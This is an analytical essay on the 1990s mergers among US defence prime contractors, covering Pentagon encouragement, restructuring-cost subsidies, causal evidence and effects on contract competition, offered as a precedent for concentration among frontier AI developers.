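# The 1990s consolidation of US defence contractors as a precedent for concentration among frontier AI developers

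## The 1993 Pentagon dinner and the companies that remained

During the 1990s, most of the largest companies building weapons for the US military merged with one another. The Department of Defense, their main customer, encouraged the mergers. In 1993 its two most senior officials told a room of executives that falling budgets could not support all their companies, and the department later paid part of the cost of merging. By 2000, five companies received nearly a third of the department's contract spending, and only two or three American suppliers remained for several kinds of weapon. Commentators still cite the episode when they argue about what happens when a government is left with few suppliers. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and governments now want both to buy from those companies and to oversee them.

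A prime contractor, or prime, is a firm that contracts directly with the government for a whole system, such as a fighter aircraft, and manages the subcontractors that make the parts. The American government is the main buyer of many such systems and the only buyer of some. Economists call a market with one buyer, or one buyer large enough to set terms, a monopsony. Such a buyer has buyer power, meaning it can hold down prices or impose conditions because suppliers depend on its present and future orders. *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2020) emphasises the future orders. The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, named after its headquarters) deals with the same firms repeatedly, so a firm that overcharges on one contract could suffer for it on the next.

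The government also has to choose between fixed-price and cost-plus contracts. Under a fixed-price contract it pays an agreed sum, and the supplier bears any overrun. Under a cost-plus contract it pays the supplier's allowable costs plus a fee, so the government bears the overrun. Federal rules generally favour fixed prices, and about 72% of the Pentagon's contract dollars between 1985 and 2001 went to fixed-price contracts. Cost-plus contracts are more common when costs are hard to estimate, as they often are for a new kind of weapon.

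### The dinner

Most American manufacturers went back to civilian goods after the Second World War, but the Korean War persuaded the country's leaders to keep weapons production going in peacetime (Mullins, 2025, *The Myths of the Last Supper*). Ronald Reagan's military build-up then increased the defence budget by 40% between 1980 and 1985. In 1977, 21 American industries sold at least a tenth of their output, directly or indirectly, to defence; by 1985, 45 did. Many companies therefore depended on a level of spending that was about to end.

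The defence budget had already begun to decline in the second half of the 1980s, before the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. From 1991 to 1996 it dropped by more than 15%. The decline was much steeper for manufacturers. Eleanor Spector, the Pentagon's director of procurement, spoke in 1998 of a 60% drop, a figure that makes sense only for equipment spending.

Les Aspin, President Clinton's first secretary of defense, and his deputy William Perry invited the heads of the big contractors to dinner at the Pentagon. The fullest account comes from a guest, Norman Augustine, then head of the missile and aerospace company Martin Marietta. In WBUR's *The last supper*, a 2023 radio programme, Augustine recalled that 20 or 25 chief executives attended and none of them knew why they were there. He was sitting next to Aspin and asked him. Aspin told him he would find out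 in a few minutes and probably would not like it.

After the meal, Perry showed the guests a chart. For each of 16 categories of military equipment, it listed the number of companies that made the equipment and the number that the department expected to be able to keep in business. The second number was two in six categories and one in seven. Augustine found this so startling that he went back the next day to ask for a copy. According to Jacques Gansler, who later ran the department's purchasing, an internal Pentagon study from the same year similarly concluded that the country needed two of its five makers of fighter aircraft and one of its three makers of bombers.

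Aspin and Perry declined to name the companies that should survive and told the executives that the choice was up to them and the market, though Defense News' *30 Years William Perry Reshaping the Industry* (2016) calls the message an ultimatum. Perry later said, "We expect defense companies to go out of business," and added that the department would stand by and watch. Augustine remembers the guests commiserating with one another on the way out, each apparently convinced that the chart was about somebody else's company. When a reporter asked the next day what had happened, Augustine said that it had been a last supper, which is how the dinner got its name.

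The exact date of the dinner is uncertain. Augustine places it in the autumn of 1993, the Wikipedia entry *Last Supper (defense industry)* gives 21 July, and Mullins gives only the year. Either date is possible, because Aspin held office from 21 January 1993 to 3 February 1994, according to *Leslie Aspin*, the Department of Defense's official biography. The difference matters little because the first of the very large mergers came in March 1994, after both dates.

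### The mergers

Carril and Duggan looked at deals between 1987 and 1999 in which both companies had been among the Pentagon's 30 largest contractors in 1990. They treated the five most valuable as the most important, and four of those went through.

| Companies | Announced | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Northrop and Grumman | 10 March 1994 | Completed 18 May 1994, as Northrop Grumman |
| Lockheed and Martin Marietta | 30 August 1994 | Completed 15 March 1995, as Lockheed Martin |
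| Boeing and McDonnell Douglas | 17 December 1996 | Completed 1 August 1997, as Boeing |
| Raytheon, Hughes Aircraft and Texas Instruments' defence business | 16 January 1997 | Completed 18 December 1997, as Raytheon |
| Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman | 3 July 1997 | Abandoned 17 July 1998 |

Defence firms also made many smaller purchases in this period. According to Augustine, about 17 organisations became part of Lockheed Martin within a couple of years. One of the earliest was General Electric's aerospace division, and Mullins cites press coverage of that purchase from November 1992, before Aspin took office. Defence firms had been merging and buying each other out since 1986, and Aspin and Perry asked them to do so more often and faster.

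The fifth deal failed because the Justice Department challenged it, with the Pentagon's support. *The Distillation of the Defense Industry* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1998) reported that the two companies together would have received 28% of the Pentagon's combined budget for procurement and research. Officials feared a near-monopoly in particular fields, above all electronic warfare (jamming and deceiving enemy sensors), where a company without a rival would have little reason to innovate. They apparently did not object to the size of the merged company in itself. Gansler said that when a merger would take a field from two firms to one, "you blow a whistle and you stop," but he insisted that policy had not changed and that consolidation should probably continue.

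### What "51 to 5" counts

The most quoted statistic about the consolidation is that 51 prime contractors became five: Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. Its best-known official source is the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022), which President Biden had ordered the year before. The report does not list the 51. Instead it cites, in a footnote, the 2002 final report of the Commission on the Future of the United States Aerospace Industry, which Congress had asked to examine the industry's health.

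The commissioners, however, wrote of "more than 50 companies". Their chart of the businesses that ended up inside each of the five between 1980 and 2001 has roughly 75 entries, but many of these, such as IBM's federal systems unit and the missile business that General Dynamics sold, were never independent companies. In their summary, the commissioners instead started from over 70 suppliers in 1980. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What's Left of the Defense Industry* similarly describes roughly 75 companies in 1980 shrinking to five primes by 2001.

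The exact figure of 51 was already in print in July 1998. Air & Space Forces Magazine had taken the five largest aerospace and electronics suppliers of the day and worked backwards to the separate companies that they had been 14 years earlier, which would be 1984. Its count included major subcontractors as well as primes. Its five were also a different five, with Litton in the place of General Dynamics. (Northrop Grumman later bought Litton.)

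The number 51 is therefore a count of the formerly separate businesses that ended up inside five firms, over a period that began about a decade before the dinner. It is not the number of companies that competed to build any one weapon in 1993. Other firms also continued to contract directly with the Pentagon, and United Technologies, TRW, General Electric and Textron, among others, all held large contracts of their own in 2000. The number of suppliers of each type of weapon, which the Department of Defense also counted, is a much more useful measure of how much choice the government lost.

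| Type of weapon | US suppliers in 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Expendable launch vehicles | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Tactical wheeled vehicles | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Rotary-wing aircraft | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Strategic missiles | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Torpedoes | 3 | 2 | 2 |

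These declines are steep even without the figure of 51. Missiles, aircraft and launch vehicles lost most of their suppliers by 1998 and none afterwards, while the number of shipbuilders kept falling. In four of the ten categories, the Pentagon started with only three or four suppliers. The number of aircraft contractors began falling long before the dinner. *Competition and Innovation in the U.S. Fixed-Wing Military Aircraft Industry* (Birkler, Bower and colleagues, 2003) counts 11 prime contractors for military aircraft in 1960. If its definition matches the department's, three of those disappeared in the next thirty years and five more in the eight years after that.

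### Four companies or five, and their share

Some writers count four giant contractors and others count five, depending on whether they include General Dynamics. It was the Pentagon's second-largest contractor in 1990 and its fourth-largest in 2000, but it took no part in the four big mergers and had sold its Fort Worth aircraft plant, space business and missile business to companies that did. The other four of the top five in 2000 all came out of those mergers, and in 1998 people in the industry called them the "megas".

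The consolidation looks less dramatic when measured by shares of spending than by the number of firms. In fiscal year 1990 the five largest contractors were McDonnell Douglas, General Dynamics, General Electric, Raytheon and Lockheed, which together received 21.7% of the Pentagon's contract dollars. In 2000 the top five were Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Raytheon, General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman, with 31.3%. Carril and Duggan show that the top-five share had stayed roughly level for nine years before it began to climb in 1994. Total contract spending fell over the decade from $217 billion to $191 billion in 2016 prices. The top five's receipts still rose, from about $47 billion to about $60 billion, while the combined receipts of all other contractors fell.

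The five companies' share rose by only ten percentage points despite so large a fall in the number of firms, partly because the Pentagon's contracts also cover fuel, construction, medical services and housekeeping. Weapons makers were never going to dominate all of those markets. The five companies' share of the 100 largest defence contracts is much higher, at 46% according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

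The merging companies were already large. The top five of 2000 descend mainly from nine companies that were among the 20 largest contractors in 1990 and together held 27.7% that year. So around six of the ten percentage points by which the top five's share rose came from putting existing business under fewer names. General Electric's sale of its aerospace division could account for much of the rest, since its share fell from 4.3% to 1.2%. Merging did not guarantee growth. Northrop Grumman had 2.3% in 2000, less than the 3.2% that Northrop and Grumman together had in 1990.

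An average over everything the Pentagon buys also hides the markets where concentration rose most. Having many firms available to clean barracks doesn't help an official who can find only one company to build a tank. Carril and Duggan divided the contracts into 97 product categories and found little change in most of them between 1984 and 1992, then substantial increases in many by 2000, especially in the larger ones.

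Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are also few, and a government could come to prefer it that way. For AI, the defence mergers raise the question of whether a government that encourages having fewer suppliers changes what it pays, what it gets for the money, and how much it can see of what those suppliers are doing.

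## How the Pentagon encouraged mergers, and whether it caused them

At the 1993 dinner, Aspin and Perry warned the companies about falling budgets but did not order anyone to merge. The Pentagon then encouraged mergers by letting merging companies charge more of their costs to the government and by advising the antitrust authorities more actively on which mergers to allow.

### The memorandum of July 1993

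On 21 July 1993 John Deutch, the under secretary of defense responsible for purchasing, issued a memorandum about restructuring costs, such as those of closing plants, moving equipment and laying off staff after a merger. (Wikipedia gives the same date for the dinner, so its editors may have mixed up the two events.) Cooper (1997), in *Defense Industry Restructuring*, explained the change to a Senate subcommittee on behalf of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The Pentagon had always paid its share of such costs when a single company reorganised. But until Deutch's memorandum, it had refused to pay them on flexibly priced contracts, such as cost-plus contracts, that passed from one company to another in a merger, because it reasoned that a contract should not cost the government more merely because it had changed hands.

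Suppose company A buys company B, which is building radars for the Pentagon under a cost-plus contract. The government agrees in writing to transfer the contract to A, which then closes B's factory and spends $10 million on severance pay and moving the machinery to its own plant. Before the memorandum, the Pentagon would have refused to let A add the $10 million to the bill for the radars. Afterwards it would pay if a contracting officer expected the closure to save the department more than $10 million overall. Under a fixed-price contract, A could not add the $10 million in either case, because the price would not depend on its costs.

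According to GAO's *Defense Restructuring Costs* (1997), an officer could also approve the costs if the merger preserved a critical defence capability. Federal rules still excluded some expenses, such as fees for the lawyers and consultants who arranged the merger.

The payments became known as "payoffs for layoffs" because the government was helping companies pay for dismissing workers. The name is a little misleading. GAO examined five mergers and found that about 15,000 workers had left as a result, but benefits and services for them made up only $89 million of the $849 million the companies spent on restructuring. More than half of the money went on disposing of and moving facilities and equipment.

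The way the Pentagon made the change was also controversial. Korb, a former assistant secretary of defense who opposed the payments, wrote in *Merger Mania* (1996) that Deutch acted after the chief executives of Martin Marietta, Lockheed, Loral and Hughes pressured Perry. Deutch called the memorandum a clarification of existing rules and published no notice of it. Congress learned of it by accident nine months later, when Martin Marietta tried to recover about $60 million of the $208 million it had paid for General Dynamics' space division.

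Korb was probably right that this was a new policy. The Pentagon's contract managers had told Deutch in June 1993 that they had disallowed such costs in the past. The aerospace industry's trade association, which supported the new policy, called it an important change. Pentagon officials told GAO that they knew of no earlier case in which the department had allowed restructuring costs on transferred contracts.

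### Advice on antitrust

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) decide whether to challenge a merger. The Pentagon can only advise them, but its advice carries weight because it is the main customer. Greenfield and Brady (2008) write in *The Changing Shape of the Defense Industry* that the Pentagon reinforced the message it gave at the dinner by advising the two agencies more actively.

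Nobody has quantified the effect of this advice, and it may have mattered more than the money. Joel Klein, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, told senators in June 1998 that a number of defence mergers had gone unchallenged over the previous five years. Mullins thinks historians and commentators blame the dinner for too much, but concedes that the Pentagon's encouragement helped some mergers escape warranted antitrust challenges.

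### What Congress added

Congress let the payments continue but made them harder to get. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1995, enacted in October 1994, barred the Pentagon from paying restructuring costs until a senior official certified that the projected savings were based on audited figures and should reduce the department's overall costs. It also required annual reports to Congress. The department's first rules under the act did not comply with it, according to GAO's August 1995 report *Defense Restructuring Costs*.

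A second law, the appropriations act for fiscal year 1997, raised the standard by requiring projected savings of at least twice the costs for mergers after 30 September 1996. The secretary of defense could accept a lower ratio if the merger preserved a critical capability, as long as savings still exceeded costs. Among the four big mergers, the stricter rule applied to Boeing's purchase of McDonnell Douglas and Raytheon's purchases, but not to the earlier ones that created Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin.

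Certification was slow. Lockheed Martin completed its merger in March 1995 but did not receive its first certification until November 1996. Until then it had to hold the restructuring costs in separate accounts, and afterwards it could generally recover them over five years. The savings that officials certified also tended to be much smaller than companies had first claimed.

### The $18 million

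By the end of September 1996 the Pentagon had paid $179.2 million in restructuring costs. The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which audits the Pentagon's suppliers, told GAO that only $18 million of this, or about 10%, resulted from the 1993 memorandum. The Pentagon paid the rest through the buyers' existing contracts or new contracts signed after the mergers, and it had historically paid such costs. Cooper concluded that the memorandum had not added substantial costs, contrary to what some people believed.

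This count came before the department had paid most of its share of the costs of the five mergers, which it estimated at $755 million. Cooper also warned that the 10% might not hold for later mergers with a different mix of contracts.

The calculation also assumes that the memorandum caused no mergers. GAO's *Defense Industry Restructuring* (1997) says that the Pentagon would have saved the $18 million only if the same mergers and restructurings had happened in the same way and at the same time without the memorandum. If the memorandum did cause a merger, everything the department paid towards that merger was a result of the memorandum. The $18 million therefore cannot show whether the policy drove the consolidation.

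The new subsidy was small. Even 10% of the full $755 million would be about $75 million, spread over five mergers and several years. Lockheed Martin's later bid for Northrop Grumman alone was worth $11.6 billion. A company would be unlikely to make a purchase that large to get such a small payment.

However, executives may have expected much more than they got. Korb reported in 1996 that Lockheed Martin expected at least $1 billion from the government for its merger. By the end of that year, officials had certified $687 million in restructuring costs for the merger, though the company expected to submit more projects. Those costs were to be shared among all of the company's customers.

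### Evidence that the policy caused the mergers

Mergers became more frequent after the dinner and the memorandum. GAO's *Defense Industry Consolidation* (1994) counted four large mergers and acquisitions in the 16 months from August 1992 to December 1993, and five more in the first seven months of 1994, nearly three times as many per month.

Earlier cuts in defence spending did not lead to similar consolidation. Korb describes the cuts after the Vietnam War as equally severe, and at that time the Pentagon rejected a claim from General Dynamics for merger costs. Greenfield and Brady calculate that the four largest contractors received an average of 17.7% of the Pentagon's contract dollars from the 1960s through the 1980s. Their share was 18.5% in 1990 and 28.1% in 1999. Falling budgets alone therefore do not explain why the industry consolidated in the 1990s and not before.

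Four chief executives lobbied for the policy, so the companies clearly valued it. According to the trade publication Army Technology, the Pentagon started the wave of mergers, which ended only when the Pentagon changed its position in 1998.

### Evidence that the mergers would have happened anyway

Some of the mergers the Pentagon paid for took place before the policy existed, so the policy cannot have caused them. Hughes bought General Dynamics' missile business in 1992 and asked the Pentagon for $112 million towards its costs. Donald Yockey, Deutch's predecessor, had the request rejected, but the department later approved payments for that merger. Martin Marietta's deal for General Electric's aerospace division also predates the memorandum. These two deals account for $521 million of the $849 million the five companies had spent on restructuring when GAO examined them.

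In 1992, a year before Perry gave the industry much the same message, Yockey told a group of defence executives that production would fall, that mergers and restructuring were inevitable, and that the Pentagon would not choose the winners. Mullins, who recounts the speech, thinks the two administrations differed mainly in attitude. President Bush's officials thought that the government should stay out, while President Clinton's thought that it had to help the industry to preserve important research and production.

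The Pentagon itself claimed only to have changed the timing. Deutch, by then deputy secretary, testified in July 1994 that companies already had strong incentives to merge and that the issue was whether they would restructure sooner or later. His successor in charge of purchasing wrote in 1997 that the payments would bring restructuring forward by a year or two. These officials were defending the policy and had every reason to give it credit, so their modesty is telling. (They were less modest when they decided whether to pay, and counted up to five years of savings.)

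Even Korb, who thought the payments were a scandal, did not think they were needed to produce mergers. He objected that taxpayers were subsidising deals that companies would have pursued anyway. As evidence, he pointed out that several companies had fought over the defence firm LTV, and that Northrop had outbid Martin Marietta for Grumman at a price nearly 40% above Grumman's market value.

Mullins goes back further, to the 1980s. She cites a 1989 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, which estimated that the number of companies supplying the Pentagon in key sectors fell from 118,489 in 1982 to 38,007 in 1987. The number of shipyards halved. Foreign competition and a shrinking civilian market hurt the suppliers, and many survivors came to depend on the military. In aircraft manufacturing, defence's share of output rose from 43% in 1977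 to 66% in 1985. Lockheed and Martin Marietta fought off takeover attempts in the 1980s, which left both more indebted and more dependent on defence work.

The loss of 80,000 suppliers is weak evidence that the prime contractors had to merge, as Lockheed and Martin Marietta did ten years later. The suppliers were overwhelmingly small firms, and they left while the defence budget was rising fast. The debt and the dependence on military orders are better evidence, because they explain why the big companies were so exposed when orders fell.

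### Hensel's correlations

Mergers were increasing across the whole American economy in the 1990s, including in banking and communications. Hensel (2007), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Patterns in Defense Industry Consolidation*, asked whether defence mergers followed this general trend or the Pentagon's budget. She took yearly figures for 1992 to 2004 from Mergerstat, a company that tracks mergers, and defined the defence sector as makers of aircraft, missiles, space vehicles and tanks. She calculated the correlation of defence mergers with mergers in the rest of the economy and with Pentagon spending. A correlation of 1 means that two series move together exactly, −1 that they move in exactly opposite directions, and 0 that they have no linear relationship.

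| Compared with | Number of defence mergers | Value of defence mergers |
|---|---|---|
| Mergers in the rest of the economy | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| All Pentagon spending, same year | −0.03 | −0.21 |
| All Pentagon spending, previous year | −0.19 | −0.29 |
| Procurement spending, same year | −0.36 | −0.38 |
| Procurement spending, previous year | −0.61 | −0.39 |

The signs are negative, as one would expect if companies merge when budgets fall. Hensel concluded that the decline in Cold War spending mattered less than economic growth, the stock market and companies' fear of being left small among larger rivals.

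Her figures support this conclusion less well than they appear to. By number of deals, the correlation with the rest of the economy (0.65) is only slightly stronger than the correlation with the previous year's procurement spending (−0.61), and 13 years of data are far too few to establish which is stronger. The previous year's procurement spending is the fairest comparison because procurement is the part of the budget that matters most to weapons makers, and companies need time to arrange a merger.

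That leaves the correlation of 0.94 by value, which depends almost entirely on the year 2000. Rebuilding the two series from Hensel's published growth rates gives the same 0.94, but leaving out 2000 reduces it to about 0.28. According to her figures, the value of mergers across the economy rose that year to nine times its previous level while their number rose by 3%, and the value then fell by 95% in 2001. This looks like a data error. The values for defence are unreliable too. Greenfield and Brady, who also used Mergerstat, found that more than half of the aerospace and defence deals between 1992 and 2006 had no recorded value.

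The number of deals is a poor guide to consolidation among the prime contractors, because it gives the purchase of a small parts maker the same weight as the creation of Lockheed Martin. Hensel's percentages imply that there were 29 defence mergers in 1992, only 10 in 1995, and 51 each in 1998 and 1999. The number was falling when Northrop bought Grumman and Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta.

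### Greenfield and Brady's tests

Greenfield and Brady used a better measure, the share of the Pentagon's contract dollars that went to its four largest contractors, and they included the Pentagon's policy in the analysis. Their data cover the 45 years from 1962 to 2006. They estimated an equation of this form:

share = b0 + b1 × (last year's share) + b2 × (last year's defence budget) + b3 × (policy) + b4 × (number of mergers in the economy) + b5 × (time)

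The policy variable equals 1 from 1993 to 1997, when the Pentagon was most actively encouraging mergers, and 0 in every other year. If encouragement made the industry more concentrated than the other factors would predict, b3 should be clearly above zero.

Greenfield and Brady's estimate of the policy's effect was positive, at 0.8 percentage points a year, but statistically insignificant. When they dropped the policy variable, the defence budget and the number of mergers in the wider economy both had the expected effects, though these were small and only weakly significant. They suggested that the unusual combination of a booming economy and a depressed defence sector might explain the consolidation, and that the Pentagon's money may have mattered more than its announcements.

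The policy may still have had an effect, even though the result was statistically insignificant. Because each year's share partly carries over into the next, an extra 0.8 points a year would add up to nearly two points by 1997. That would be substantial compared with the rise of about five points in the four largest contractors' share between 1990 and 1996. The margin of error is wide enough to include both no effect and an effect as large as the entire rise. The budget was also low in the years when the policy was in force, which makes it hard to separate their effects. When all the variables were in the equation together, the budget was insignificant as well.

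Brady and Greenfield returned to the question with another method in *Competing Explanations of U.S. Defense Industry Consolidation in the 1990s* (2010). They looked for structural breaks, which are points where a data series changes abruptly. If the Pentagon had caused the consolidation, one might expect breaks in the defence figures in about 1993 that did not appear elsewhere. They found breaks in the early 1980s and throughout the 1990s, roughly in line with changes in the wider economy, and concluded that economy-wide factors drove the consolidation largely independently of the Pentagon's policy. Mullins quotes their view that it would have happened "with or without" the department's explicit approval.

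This is a reasonable reading, but the general merger boom and the Pentagon's encouragement overlapped, so matching dates cannot rule out that the policy also contributed. Mullins relies on Hensel and on Brady and Greenfield for her statistical evidence, so her agreement is not an independent test. The strongest evidence that the policy was not the main cause is that companies were already making large purchases in 1992, and the officials who wrote the policy said it would only speed up consolidation.

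### Where the encouragement stopped

By 1996 the mergers were causing a problem for the Pentagon. Lockheed Martin was buying Loral, which made electronic parts for McDonnell Douglas's fighters, and McDonnell Douglas announced it would stop buying from Loral once its rival owned it. Paul Kaminski, the Pentagon's head of purchasing, wrote to McDonnell Douglas that this could raise the cost or lower the quality of its aircraft. In January 1997 Kaminski said the department was worried about vertical integration, in which a company owns the suppliers of its parts and can therefore refuse to sell those parts to its competitors (Garamone, 1997, *Defense Industry Mergers Earn New Look*). Later that year the Justice Department let Raytheon buy Hughes and Texas Instruments' defence business only after Raytheon agreed to sell certain divisions.

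Lockheed Martin's bid for Northrop Grumman came next, and was the largest acquisition the Justice Department had ever challenged. The government was concerned about submarine sonar and aircraft radar as well as electronic warfare. Lockheed Martin would also have controlled an electronics supplier that Boeing's aircraft relied on. Lockheed Martin replied that the Pentagon could watch how it chose its suppliers, and pointed out that it bought the mission computers for its F-16 fighters from Raytheon.

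Parts of the government disagreed about the merger. In 1997 the Navy had thought it might increase competition, because Lockheed Martin had little experience of naval aircraft and Northrop Grumman's knowledge would help it compete with Boeing for the Joint Strike Fighter. Lockheed Martin abandoned the merger in July 1998, two months before the trial was due to start. According to Greenfield and Brady, the Pentagon also stopped reimbursing restructuring costs that year. They suggest that the Pentagon's policy may not have changed, since it had only promised to support consolidation for as long as it made sense.

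The government has been inconsistent since then. In 2018 it allowed Northrop Grumman to buy Orbital ATK, one of the two major makers of solid rocket motors, which power missiles. When Lockheed Martin tried to buy the other, Aerojet Rocketdyne, the FTC sued, and Lockheed Martin abandoned the purchase in February 2022. The FTC argued that the deal would eliminate the last independent American supplier of key parts for missile propulsion and let Lockheed Martin cut off its competitors' supply.

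Clark (2022), in *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security’s—Not Competition’s—Sake*, attributes the difference simply to a change of administration. That may be part of the reason, but the 2018 purchase left one independent maker, while the 2022 purchase would have left none. The government had also seen what could go wrong. Clark notes that Boeing withdrew from the competition to build a new nuclear missile after 2018, reportedly in part because it depended on Orbital ATK for the rocket motor.

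The claim that consolidation would have happened with or without the Pentagon's approval is plausible if the Pentagon had stayed neutral, since the companies could probably have done without the subsidy. It is much less plausible if the Pentagon had objected, because the largest mergers could not have gone ahead against determined opposition. In 1992 the Bush administration successfully challenged Alliant Techsystems' purchase of Olin's ammunition business, and Lockheed Martin's attempts to buy Northrop Grumman and Aerojet Rocketdyne both collapsed after the government went to court.

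The defence mergers are therefore weak evidence that a government can create concentration by encouraging it and offering a small subsidy. Such measures may speed up an existing trend, perhaps by a year or two in this case. If AI developers begin to merge because of the cost of training models, official encouragement could have a similar effect, but the decision whether to allow the mergers would matter more.

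## What consolidation did to prices and contract terms

Economic theory does not predict whether the defence mergers would raise prices. A company with fewer rivals can usually charge more, but a merged company can also close a half-empty factory or a spare headquarters and pass some of the savings on to its customers. The Pentagon's bargaining power as a buyer may also have held prices down.

The evidence is much better on contract terms than on prices. In the markets where the mergers raised concentration most, the Pentagon awarded more money without competition and used more cost-plus contracts than it otherwise would have. Researchers have not found that it paid more on average, but a moderate increase could easily go undetected in their data.

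### How Carril and Duggan isolated the mergers

Carril and Duggan used the Pentagon's records of unclassified contracts worth at least $25,000 from fiscal years 1985 to 2001. The records cover 4.3 million actions that created or changed a contract, so one contract can appear many times. For each action, the records include the product or service, the company, the amount of money, the contract type, whether the Pentagon held a competition, and whether more than one company bid. Carril and Duggan sorted the actions into 97 markets, such as guided missiles, ships, and research and development, and calculated totals for each market in each year.

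Carril and Duggan measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market. It ranges from near 0, when there are many small firms, to 1 for a monopoly. Four firms with a quarter of the market each would give an HHI of 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. The average in Carril and Duggan's data was about 0.065, about the same as in a market shared equally by 15 firms.

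Simply checking whether concentrated markets had less competition for contracts would be misleading, because something else could cause both. If one company discovers a much better way to make radars, it will win more contracts, which raises concentration, and officials may stop asking anyone else to bid. Concentration and the lack of competition could both rise in this way without either causing the other. A lack of competition can also affect concentration, because high profits from uncompeted contracts may attract new firms and so reduce it.

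Carril and Duggan therefore looked only at the part of the rise in concentration that came from the four big mergers. For each market, they calculated how much a merger would raise the HHI if the companies' shares were added together and nothing else changed. If the two companies have shares *a* and *b*, the rise is:

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

A merger raises the HHI, a measure of market concentration, by twice the product of the merging firms' market shares. Two firms with 10% each would raise it by 2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.02. Carril and Duggan used shares from the three years before each merger so that the merger could not affect them.

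Economists call a variable like this an instrument. It should change the suspected cause (here, concentration) without affecting the outcome in any other way. Lockheed's merger with Martin Marietta illustrates how an instrument works.

| Market | Lockheed's share | Martin Marietta's share | Expected rise in HHI | Actual rise a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided missiles | 21.62% | 4.86% | 0.021 | about 0.04 |
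| Research and development | 10.56% | 8.95% | 0.019 | about 0.03 |
| Weapons other than missiles | 0.02% | 20.68% | 0.0001 | 0.006 |

Martin Marietta was a big supplier in the third market, but Lockheed sold almost nothing there, so the merger removed no real competitor. It did remove one in missiles, so if concentration affects how the Pentagon buys, its missile purchases should have changed more after 1995 than its purchases of other weapons.

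Carril and Duggan then estimated an equation of this form for all 97 markets:

outcome = (a constant for each market) + (a constant for each year) + β × HHI

The study used the instrument to predict the HHI, with a constant for each market and each year. The market constants remove lasting differences between markets, such as competition being rare for building submarines but common for cleaning offices. The year constants remove anything that affected all markets at once, such as a falling budget. They also remove much of the effect of two laws, passed in 1994 and 1996, that simplified federal purchasing. The most important change in those laws applied to contracts below $100,000, which made up only 0.7% of contract spending.

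On average, the HHI rose by 1.27 points for every point the formula predicted, which is reasonably close, but individual mergers fit the prediction much less well. In markets where Northrop and Grumman overlapped, the HHI rose about nine times as much as predicted, so something else was probably concentrating those markets at the same time. In markets where Boeing and McDonnell Douglas overlapped, the HHI did not detectably rise.

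### Less competition and more cost-plus contracts

Carril and Duggan express their results as the effect of a merger between two firms that each have 10% of a market, which they assume raises the HHI by 0.02. *Appendix for "The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement"* (Carril and Duggan, 2020) also gives 95% confidence ranges that remain valid even if the instrument is a weak predictor of concentration. The following ranges are scaled to the same merger.

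| Outcome in the affected market | Average | Estimated effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of money awarded without competition or on a single bid | 42% | up 6.8 points | up 3.6 to 18.1 points |
| Share of money in fixed-price contracts | 85% | down 5.1 points | down 1.3 to 12.9 points |
| Total spending | – | down 9% | down 1% to 23% |

The first effect is an increase of about a sixth. The second means that cost-plus contracts grew by about a third, from 15% of the money to 20%. The ranges are wide, so the direction of these effects is much better established than their size.

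These contract terms matter because officials think they waste money. In 2009 President Obama told federal agencies to rely less on uncompeted and cost-plus contracts.

The share of all Pentagon contract actions that were awarded through competition rose from 70.5% in 1990 to 77.4% in 2000, and from 36% to 51% among the five largest contractors. Carril and Duggan's year constants remove this general increase, so their estimates compare markets with one another. The estimates imply that competition would have increased more, or fallen less, in the affected markets without the mergers. The overall share of contract actions that were fixed-price fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, in the same direction as the estimated effect.

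The terms may have changed for at least three reasons, some more worrying than others. An auction is less useful with two bidders than with five, so officials may have sensibly decided that direct negotiation would work better. They may have had no choice because only one company could make the product. Or the merged companies may have used their stronger position to demand cost-plus contracts. Carril and Duggan cite research that supports the third explanation, which found that American hospitals with few local competitors negotiate contracts that leave more of the risk with insurers.

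### The merger that never happened

Companies might have chosen to merge in markets where they already expected competition to decline. If so, Carril and Duggan would be blaming the mergers for a decline that was going to happen anyway.

Lockheed Martin's blocked bid for Northrop Grumman provides a placebo test of whether companies' expectations explained the results. The test uses the increase in each market's HHI that the merger would have caused if it had taken effect in fiscal year 1999. If expectations were the explanation, uncompeted contracts should have become more common in the markets where the two companies overlapped, even without a merger, but they did not. The placebo result for fixed-price contracts also pointed away from that explanation, but its margin of error was too wide to support a firm conclusion.

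The government blocked that merger because it considered the deal unusually harmful, so it may not be a good stand-in for the others. Carril and Duggan therefore also invented mergers, in 500 sets of four, between randomly chosen large contractors that had not taken part in the real ones. Results as statistically strong as those for the real mergers appeared in 4.0% of the sets for competition and 7.6% for fixed-price contracts. The competition finding therefore meets the usual 5% standard, while the fixed-price finding narrowly misses it.

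Another of their checks allows each market to continue on its pre-1994 trend. This reduces the estimated effect on competition by about 40%, though the effect remains statistically significant. The effect on fixed-price contracts shrinks less but becomes only weakly significant. The mergers therefore probably reduced competition for contracts, but the headline figure of 6.8 points may well be too high.

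### Three tests of cost

The contract records do not contain unit prices. They list how much the Pentagon spent on missiles but not how many it received. Carril and Duggan tried to get around this problem in three ways.

The simplest approach was to look at total spending in each market. As the table shows, it fell where the mergers raised concentration. But spending depends on quantity as well as price, and the Pentagon may have bought fewer of the merging companies' products. The decline also stops being statistically significant when Carril and Duggan allow for earlier trends. The decline is some evidence against a large price increase, but it does not show that mergers made weapons cheaper.

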